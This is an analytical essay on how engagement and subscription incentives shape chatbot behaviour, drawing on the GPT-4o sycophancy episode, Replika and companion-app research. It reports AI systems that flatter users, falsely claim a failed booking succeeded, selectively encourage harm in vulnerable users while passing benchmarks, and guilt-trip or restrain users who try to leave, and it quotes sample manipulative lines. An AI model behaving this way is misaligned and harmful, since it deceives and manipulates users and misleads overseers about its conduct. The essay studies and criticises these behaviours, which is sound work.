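The pressure entered twice, through the training reward and through the choice between candidates. The A/B test used to make that choice was supposed to check the training, but it was a weak check because it counted approval and return visits, and engineers had just trained the model to win approval.

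As an emergency measure, the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, before the full rollback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback made a version from late March the default again, though chief executive Sam Altman had described that version, among others, as too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, announced changes to its training techniques and system prompts. In the longer account, OpenAI committed to treating behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These are sensible fixes for this specific fault, but the company did not say that it would stop using feedback or usage figures.

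OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) is the company's clearest statement of what it does not pursue. It says OpenAI cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. It also says OpenAI watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to "subscribe for the long haul". Return visits are the measure on which HH did so well. In terms of the margin formula, OpenAI disclaims an interest in more messages but keeps one in lower churn, which fits a business built on flat subscriptions.

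OpenAI argues in its defense that people return to things that are useful, which is often true. A company that ignored return visits would find it harder to learn whether its product was good. But managers go wrong when they treat return visits as sufficient evidence of that. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This shows that there was a business target close to the people who build the product, but not that anyone trained a model to meet it.

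### Prompts and interfaces

A company can also optimize a chatbot without retraining it. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, does so by revising the system prompt. *SAGE* (2026) describes a process in which software reads recent conversations and proposes revised prompts. Clinicians review the proposals, and the company tests one to three of them against the current prompt on real users. The main measure of success is whether new users come back the next day.

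The developers say they don't use a clinical measure such as the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, because surveys burden users and many people stop answering them, while software logs return visits automatically. They add that Ash users who engage more also tend to improve more on the PHQ-9. This is reasonable support for the choice, but not proof. People who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app, and a prompt that brings more people back on the second day won't necessarily help them recover. To its credit, the company first discards any prompt that does worse on its tests of safety or sycophancy. Next-day return is still the main measure for comparing the prompts that pass.

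Interface changes can be just as effective. Irvine and colleagues found in an experiment that delaying Chai's replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%. Meta's team let its characters send unrequested pictures, and Nie and colleagues credit this as the main reason for a further 2.1% rise in breadth, though the same version included other improvements. Designers can also use the interface to discourage long sessions, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it added a pop-up to ChatGPT to ask users whether it was a good time for a break.

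The interface also determines what engineers can learn from users. An app with a heart button records which replies people love. Few apps give users a way to report that a reply turned out to be wrong a month later, so the training data rarely includes that feedback.

### Does training for approval produce deception?

The company cases show flattery, false goodbyes and more cheerful replies, but experiments are needed to test whether the same kind of training can produce outright lying. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had other language models play the users and rate its replies, trained it on the good and bad ratings, and repeated the cycle.

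They did this in four settings. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In therapy-style chats, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. In the other two settings, it learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure about a risky step, and to agree with even extreme views when users asked about politics. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

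In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement and described those users in the prompt as gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage harm in those users and give the rest proper advice. This is more troubling than a model learning to lie when every user rewards lying, which is to be expected. The model still treated the two groups differently when the prompt gave other clues to who the responsive users were. A companion app with a long memory of each user would have plenty of such clues.

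Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's safety benchmark scores but changed the behavior little. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

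All the users in the study were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice, and they concede that the setting with risky decisions was unrealistic. They also trained on conversations of only one or two turns, because longer ones made the training unstable. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can lead a chatbot to do when such users exist, but it does not estimate how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

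In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. A simulated audience of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one variant, on the audience's comments as well. A stronger model checked the trained models' messages against the original facts. The table gives the figures for the variant with comments.

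| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. The paper's summary reports relative changes, which make the effects sound larger. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" corresponds to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The summary pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but in the results tables the two figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. The largest effect was Qwen's on social media, where the increase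 was substantial, at about 31 more false posts per thousand.

There were two exceptions. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, and Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better. Competition for approval can evidently teach a model to deceive, but winning did not always depend on deception. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which confirms that the persuasive gains carried over to people but doesn't show that the false claims caused them.

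Later work has extended these findings without settling them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against one another for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each attempt. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so, according to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). The competition changed only the agents' prompts. However, in one setting a Qwen model already had a deception rate of 88% before any rewriting, although its instructions did not mention deception. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among bargaining agents, and warns of the same risk wherever companies train agents to maximize financial returns.

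*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found much weaker effects. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded business results, the rate of deception had risen by two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. A second model lied in 21% of cases at the start and 23–25% after business-directed training by other methods, again with wide margins of error. Fifty steps is a short run (Meta's work on hearts took about 10,000), so the null result does not refute the earlier studies. It does suggest that rewarding business results won't quickly make every model deceptive. The study also found that one kind of training could make a model's lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent, an effect that counting lies would miss.

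### Nobody has to intend it

The published record does not show anyone in the company cases asking for a dishonest chatbot. In the ordinary course of work, a manager asks for better retention, an engineer adds a feedback signal that seems informative, and an analyst reports which version won. If flattering replies bring slightly more people back, this process will tend to select them even when nobody has noticed the flattery. Repeating the cycle, as Meta did 15 times, lets small advantages accumulate.

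A company with good intentions is still responsible, particularly after someone has raised a warning. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong before the release, and Meta's researchers measured the fall in helpfulness. Once a company has a warning like these, it is choosing how much of one goal to give up for another.

Outsiders can see very little of how a revenue target reaches training. They can talk to the finished model, but they can't see how its rewards were weighted, which candidate models were rejected, or what results decided the choice. Even unusually open papers omit important details. Nie and colleagues report percentage gains in "engagement depth" without saying whether it counts messages, minutes or something else, and they describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque. Critics therefore have more to examine when a company publishes its methods, but a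 company that publishes nothing may be training for revenue just as much.

Testing the finished product has limits too. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the models often scored about as well as before training. When only 2% of users had been open to manipulation, the scores did not differ. An outside tester would have to present the chatbot with the kind of user it had learned to exploit, and the records that could identify such users belong to the company.

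## Does a flat subscription reward honesty or flattery?

Of the four revenue models, the flat subscription seems most likely to reward honesty. Ana pays $10 a month for her AI companion, Leo, so the company earns its money by giving her something she wants to keep. No advertiser pays for her attention, and nobody earns a commission when Leo recommends a brand of coffee. The company also has no direct reason to keep her talking longer, since extra messages only add to its costs.

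*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument with a mathematical model of when a service such as ChatGPT should put ads in its answers and when it should leave them out to win subscribers. In the model, the service does best to show an ad only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer. The more a subscription is worth, the fewer answers should carry ads, and competition also favors fewer ads. But the model doesn't cover flattery. A company can keep ads out of Leo's answers and still train him to tell Ana that her café plan is brilliant.

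The cost of long chats is also a weak safeguard, because each reply costs little. A manager who believed that long evenings with Leo made Ana even slightly more likely to renew would pay for them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising all benefit when users engage for longer. For a flat subscription, this is true only if longer use reduces cancellations or leads free users to pay.

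### What a renewal tells the company

The argument for subscriptions relies on users' freedom to leave. If users cancel when a companion stops being good for them, the company has to keep it good for them. But they might also renew because the companion flatters them, because they would miss it, or because they forgot to cancel.

Attachment makes renewal an even poorer guide. Ana can cancel a music service and find the same songs on another, but she can't easily move Leo to a competitor, because the company runs the character and stores his memory of their conversations. The more attached she is, the worse the service can get before she leaves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites evidence that active Replika users expect to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and rate it as closer and more supportive than a close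 friend.

Subscriptions may still reward honesty in the long run. If Leo talks Ana into opening a café that fails, she could eventually blame him and cancel. But companies often choose between versions of a model using short tests, which can end before such cancellations happen. Suppose an honest Leo loses 10% of his subscribers every month, while a flattering Leo loses 8% a month for the first three months and then 14% a month as people see the results of his bad advice.

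| | Honest Leo | Flattering Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers left out of 1,000 after 1 month | 900 | 920 |
| After 3 months | 729 | 779 |
| After 6 months | 531 | 495 |
| Lifetime value at a margin of $8 a month | $80 | $67 |

In this invented example, the flattering version earns the company $13 less per subscriber, but it would win any test lasting up to four months. Chai's retention test ran for 30 days, and Meta's tests ran for seven days.

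Many companion apps also let people chat for free and charge for extras, so the company has to make a first sale before it can earn renewals. Chen and Hiniker point to some dating platforms that sent deceptive teasers, such as "someone likes you", to bring people back or sell them a subscription. Match Group, which used the tactic, came under a US Federal Trade Commission order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires easier cancellation. Charging a flat fee evidently did not stop a company from misleading lonely people to make a sale.

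### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Without knowing the verdict, they read a reply that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's answers compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

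| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of returning for similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A company that surveyed its users after each chat would therefore have judged the sycophantic version the better product, even though it made people less willing to apologize.

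However, the comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery. In the live experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (2025). Some of the preference may be a dislike of being told off, and the researchers acknowledge they had no neutral group.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 people had short chats with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. The researchers produced the neutral replies by having a language model remove validating phrases from ordinary ones. Of the participants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to explain that it understood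 them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

In another of the studies, 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal problems with one of the three chatbots or using no chatbot. By the end, users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and users of the sycophantic version did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which validation could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

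For a company, the more practical question is whether users want more flattery than chatbots already give them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an unmodified model with a version instructed to put accuracy first and two sycophantic versions, one mild and one strong. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on their emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either sycophantic version above the unmodified model. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences. The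 quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either, so people do not seem to have gained anything measurable from the accuracy-first version in that task.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 US adults to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants made some of these decisions after talking to a chatbot that behaved like a typical assistant, and others after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. After each chat, they chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave people a reason to choose what they actually preferred. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also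 slightly less keen to use it again, though this difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

The researchers also found that the typical assistant chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's first inclination. Talking to it still moved people away from that inclination on average, and their answers became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The arguments on the other side were apparently still useful. Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic.

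Together, these experiments suggest that people like a chatbot that is on their side better than a cold or critical one, but there is little evidence that they want more flattery than they already get. A subscription company may therefore face pressure mainly when it tries to make its model more honest. If engineers trained Leo to stand his ground as firmly as Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version, the company's satisfaction scores would probably fall, and a cautious manager might cancel the change.

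Flattery could be more or less off-putting from a companion app than from an assistant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because the agreement seemed fake or manipulative. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that endorsement raised people's belief in a chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like. Leo is warm by design, so his flattery might put Ana off sooner than an assistant's would. But she has known him for months, while the participants in these experiments had just met their chatbot.

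None of these experiments measured whether anyone paid or renewed. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return, and even the choice in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment cost participants nothing. Chai measured real retention among its users, but not honesty. The flattering version of GPT-4o brought people back more often, but no published figures show how it affected subscriptions. This evidence does not establish that flattery secures renewals, though that is a reasonable prediction.

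### What lonely people may be paying for

People may also renew because a companion helps them. The strongest evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a series of experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) describe the methods in an earlier working paper with the same title. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It did not change significantly with YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The groups were small (54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to a person) because the researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for misreading one confusing question. The results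 held when the researchers included them.

In a larger experiment, 314 people completed a week of talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day. Their loneliness fell by about six points per session on average. Another 362 people, who only reported how lonely they felt each day, also became less lonely over the week, so there is little sign that the chatbot sessions produced a lasting improvement. The published article describes the reductions as "momentary".

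De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,381 people to test why AI companions reduce loneliness. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an unemotional assistant built on the same model reduced it by 2.1. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard, which mattered more than how competently the chatbot conversed.

A monthly fee suits an app that relieves loneliness only temporarily, so that users need it again the next day. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Replika's investors told De Freitas that reducing loneliness was one of the app's main features. Users seem to value this too. In the working paper's analysis of app reviews, 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Those Replika reviews averaged 4.7 stars, while its other reviews averaged 4.0. This is only indirect evidence of why people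 pay, because reviewers may not be subscribers and the researchers paid the people in their experiments to take part.

A companion could more easily be honest if it could make people feel heard without flattering them. In the week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues instructed their chatbot to be caring but not overly enthusiastic, which suggests that heavy flattery is unnecessary. But they did not vary how much it agreed with people, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies people felt more emotionally supported by a sycophantic chatbot than by a neutral one. Being agreed with may be part of feeling heard. An honest Leo could still listen to Ana, remember what she told him and take her disappointment seriously. This would probably preserve much of the benefit, though perhaps not all.

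Longer studies are less encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in which first-year students texted either a supportive chatbot or a student they did not know. The chatbot improved their mood, but texting a stranger reduced loneliness more. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed 2,149 adults for a year in a survey covered by PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*. Their paper, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, reports that people who used chatbots more for company later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the order was reversed, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. A survey like this cannot establish which causes which.

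If lonely people use companions more, the company's most reliable customers may be those who stay lonely. If Leo helped Ana make three good friends, she would benefit greatly, but the company might lose her subscription. The flat fee rewards the company much more for making her feel better this evening than for making her need Leo less. This is a prediction from incentives, and the studies above do not show any company acting on it.

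### Replika and the relationship its maker could change

In early 2023, people could chat with a Replika companion as a friend for free. A subscription of about $70 a year let them make the relationship romantic and take part in erotic role-play, in which the user and the character write a sexual scene together. De Freitas and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

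Selling romance this way charges users for the character's apparent feelings. A user who treats the app as fiction is buying a different genre, but someone who believes the companion loves them should find it awkward that it became romantic when they paid. Replika's app-store page encouraged that belief by promising to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you".

In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play, around the time an Italian regulator acted against the app. Companions that had engaged in it a week earlier began to refuse. Some affected users had already paid for a year. De Freitas and colleagues note that users' reactions resembled grief. Many users complained that their companion's whole personality had changed, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, chief executive Eugenia Kuyda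 let users who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version, but not those who had joined later.

Luka, like any responsible company, had to be able to change its model, whether to fix a fault or to protect children. OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o even though some users had liked it. But Luka had sold what felt to its buyers like a commitment from a particular partner, when they had bought access to software that the company could rewrite overnight. Leo makes the same mistake if he tells Ana, "I'll always be here for you." He cannot promise that, because the company decides how long he exists and what he is like. An honest company would make this clear before she pays for the romance.

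The episode also tests the idea that subscribers can discipline a company by leaving. They had some influence, since Luka partly reversed the change within about two months, though outsiders cannot tell how much cancellations mattered compared with public anger. But for people who wanted their old companion back, the attachment that had made them loyal customers also made leaving a poor remedy, because no competitor could sell them that companion.

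### Which duties does a flat fee protect?

A flat fee does most to protect the duty to disclose whose interests the companion serves. In an ordinary conversation, Leo has no hidden sponsor to disclose, and Ana knows whom she pays. This protection doesn't apply when Leo advises her on an upgrade or renewal, as he did with the yearly plan.

A flat subscription has a mixed effect on the duty to be truthful about the world. Good advice can earn renewals, and the experiments give companies little reason to make their models more flattering than they are now. But the experiments also suggest that users would give lower ratings to a model that corrected them more firmly. An assistant that people pay for mainly to do work probably faces less of this pressure than a companion app, because bad code or a wrong figure often shows up quickly, while users may never trace bad advice about a friendship back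 to the chatbot.

In a companion app, a flat fee puts the most strain on the AI's duty to be truthful about itself. Attachment keeps people subscribed, and a character who seems to love them and promises to stay is likely to deepen it. The flat fee removes most of the direct profit from manipulating Ana into staying in any one conversation, but it makes her decisions to subscribe, upgrade and cancel worth a great deal to the company. A guilt-tripping or needy message from Leo would be most profitable when she is making those decisions.

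## What do companions say when a user tries to leave, and does it pay?

Users leave an AI companion for the evening far more often than they cancel a subscription. When a user says they are logging off, the app can still send one reply to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined that reply in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first in an audit of real apps and then in experiments.

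Many people do say goodbye to a program. According to the Harvard Gazette, between 11% and 20% of users said so explicitly when leaving, depending on the data set, and on some apps the share passed half after longer conversations. (The paper's closing discussion says "nearly a quarter", for three apps.)

### The audit of 1,200 farewells

The researchers collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user in every conversation, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". After GPT-4o and the companion had exchanged four pairs of messages, the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now," and recorded the reply. This is a fair way to compare apps, but it cannot show how often people who have used a companion for months receive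 such replies.

Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
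| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, designed for mental health and wellness, never did. Most accounts quote an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. The rate across all 1,200 replies was 31%, so the abstract is wrong to give 37.4% for the full sample. Accounts that mention five apps and accounts that mention six describe the same audit.

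The replies classed as manipulative vary widely. A human friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness, and many people would take it as a compliment. The two authors agreed almost perfectly when sorting the replies, but that shows only that they applied their own categories consistently. Emotional neglect and restraint are much harder to excuse, and they appeared in at most 129 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or 13%. Some replies also breach the chatbot's duty to tell the truth about itself by falsely suggesting that it takes selfies or needs Ana to stay.

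### Do these replies keep people talking?

To find out, the researchers ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they filed their analysis plan before collecting data. After exclusions, 3,458 participants remained.

In the first, 1,161 people each spent 15 minutes chatting with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then had to send one of three goodbye messages. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell ("Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day") or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. The researchers did not test the audit's other tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although the Harvard Gazette's account implies that they tested all six. Participants could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

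| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 |

After each of the five tactics, people stayed longer and wrote more than after the neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14x" comes from the second row, where people sent about 14 times more messages than the control group (nearly 16 times as many). The multiple is so large because the control group hardly wrote anything. In absolute terms, the most effective line added about 82 seconds and three and a half messages, and the plea "I exist solely for you" added 26 seconds and less than one message.

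Some of this gain may have little to do with manipulation. The neutral farewell closed the conversation, while the fear-of-missing-out line ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") left it unfinished, and it is ordinary politeness to ask what the thing is. A comparison with a harmless open question, such as whether Ana would like a reminder tomorrow, would have helped to separate the effect of manipulation from that of politeness. The software also chose when to end the session, so participants had no pressing reason to leave, such as a bus to catch or a child to put to bed.

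#### Curiosity, anger and manners

After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie replied. The researchers then checked whether each tactic raised a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity helped explain all three measures of engagement after the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people complained in short bursts. Enjoyment and guilt did not help explain engagement. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings.

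Participants were also unlikely to feel guilty. They had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, and the researchers expected guilt to require a closer relationship. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Ana would react, since she has talked to Leo for months.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least once more. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Forty-three percent answered politely, and one participant, after several pleas from Jessie, wrote back, "You have been more than enough." Others were less gentle ("Are you threatening me?"). So much of the measured "engagement" was people trying to leave politely. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that they still respond socially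 in ways they don't really control.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population, compared the neutral farewell with the fear-of-missing-out line after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The line worked equally well after both, so the tactic does not need a bond with the user, at least to raise curiosity. People who received it were more curious than the control group (about 68 out of 100, against 50 to 52), but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the control group did.

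### The cost to the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app called Companiona, in which a user said "I'm going to head off now" and the companion replied. They then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to speak badly of it, and whether the company should be legally liable. An asterisk marks a score that differed reliably from the score for the neutral reply.

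| Companion's reply | Intention to quit | Bad word of mouth | Perceived liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Restraint | 74* | 67* | 76* |
| Emotional neglect | 70* | 62* | 76* |
| Pressure to respond | 60* | 52* | 61 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66* |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 |

Messages that used restraint or emotional neglect harmed the company most, and people also more often thought it deserved to be sued for them. The fear-of-missing-out message, which had kept people longest, did the company no harm that the experiment could detect. The liability scores are the least reliable, because answers to the two questions about legal blame were only weakly correlated, so the researchers had to analyze them separately.

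These are reactions to an imagined product, but the first experiment also drew a little bad publicity in real life. A participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, and other participants called their versions "clingy" and "possessive". One compared the chatbot to a former partner who had threatened suicide. In a more extreme case, Chen and Hiniker report that a companion itself threatened suicide when a user suggested ending the relationship.

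De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation that plays on the fear of missing out. This seems to differ slightly from his own data, in which readers rated that line as more manipulative than the neutral reply but apparently did not mind enough to want to leave. *The Prompt* (2026), the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a later talk, adds that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they perceive manipulative intent. The curiosity hook therefore fails, at least in part, the test of whether a message would still influence Ana if she knew how and why it reached her. It would pass if Leo really had something useful to tell her, such as that she had an early appointment.

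### Does it pay?

The experiments did not measure profit, but the margin formula can roughly estimate it. Suppose Ana says goodbye to Leo every night, 30 times a month, and a tactic works on her each time as well as it did on the participants. The other figures come from the earlier example: 1,000 messages a month, $0.002 in compute per reply, a price of either $10 flat or $0.01 per message, and 10% monthly churn.

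| | Fear of missing out | Emotional neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra messages a month | 101 | 21 |
| Change in margin, flat fee | −$0.20 | −$0.04 |
| Change in margin, metered | +$0.81 | +$0.17 |
| Churn at which the metered gain disappears | 11.0% | 10.2% |

Under the flat fee, both tactics lose a little money unless they also make Ana less likely to cancel. Under metered pricing, both bring in more, but the needy plea ("I exist solely for you") earns so little that a rise in monthly churn from 10% to just over 10.2% would erase the gain. Nobody can convert a 24-point rise in stated intention to quit into a churn rate, but if even a small part of it leads to actual cancellations, the plea loses money under either pricing scheme.

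The curiosity hook looks better for the company, since it gains more and provokes users less. This weakens the hope that customers will punish manipulation, because users in the last experiment complained about the tactics that worked less well. Some advice to companies also leaves room for the curiosity hook. De Freitas suggested to the Harvard Gazette that apps reconsider their manipulative tactics or "at least, consider maybe only using some of them". msg global's *Manipulative Tactics of AI Chatbots* recommends polite, "curiosity-driven prompts" over coercion and guilt. A company that followed this advice would probably annoy fewer users, but it could still keep them longer than they meant to stay.

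The calculation could be wrong in either direction. "One more thing" should stop working by the tenth night if what follows is never worth hearing. A needy plea could work better on Ana than on a stranger because she cares about Leo, and she might be too attached to quit over it. A hook she resists tonight might still bring her back tomorrow, which an experiment with a ten-minute window could not detect.

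The limited evidence from real use gives little support to the idea that longer sessions lead to renewals. In Chai's test, retention improved least with the version that lengthened conversations most. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had learned about manipulative goodbyes in character chatbots and said that this "has started to push me away from those platforms". This is only one person, but it is the kind of departure we would expect from the results of the last experiment.

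To find out whether manipulative goodbyes pay, a company would have to randomly assign real subscribers to get either a plain goodbye or a manipulative one for several months, then compare renewals. Companies can run such a test, but the manipulative goodbye would do better in a short one, just as flattery would.

### Did anyone intend it?

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* documents what the apps do but does not establish why. It lists the companies' training, their developers' prompts and unplanned effects of fine-tuning as possible causes, and it does not determine whether designers know how common the behavior is. According to msg global, De Freitas has stressed that companies may not always realize their chatbots do this.

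Companies could plausibly be designing these replies on purpose, since the motive is obvious and the technique is old. Shopping websites have long shown pop-up offers to visitors who are about to leave. But a company could also instruct Leo only to be affectionate and keep the conversation going, and the model could easily make Ana feel guilty as a result. The suicide threat in Chen and Hiniker's study also looks more accidental than planned, since it is hard to imagine a product team requesting it.

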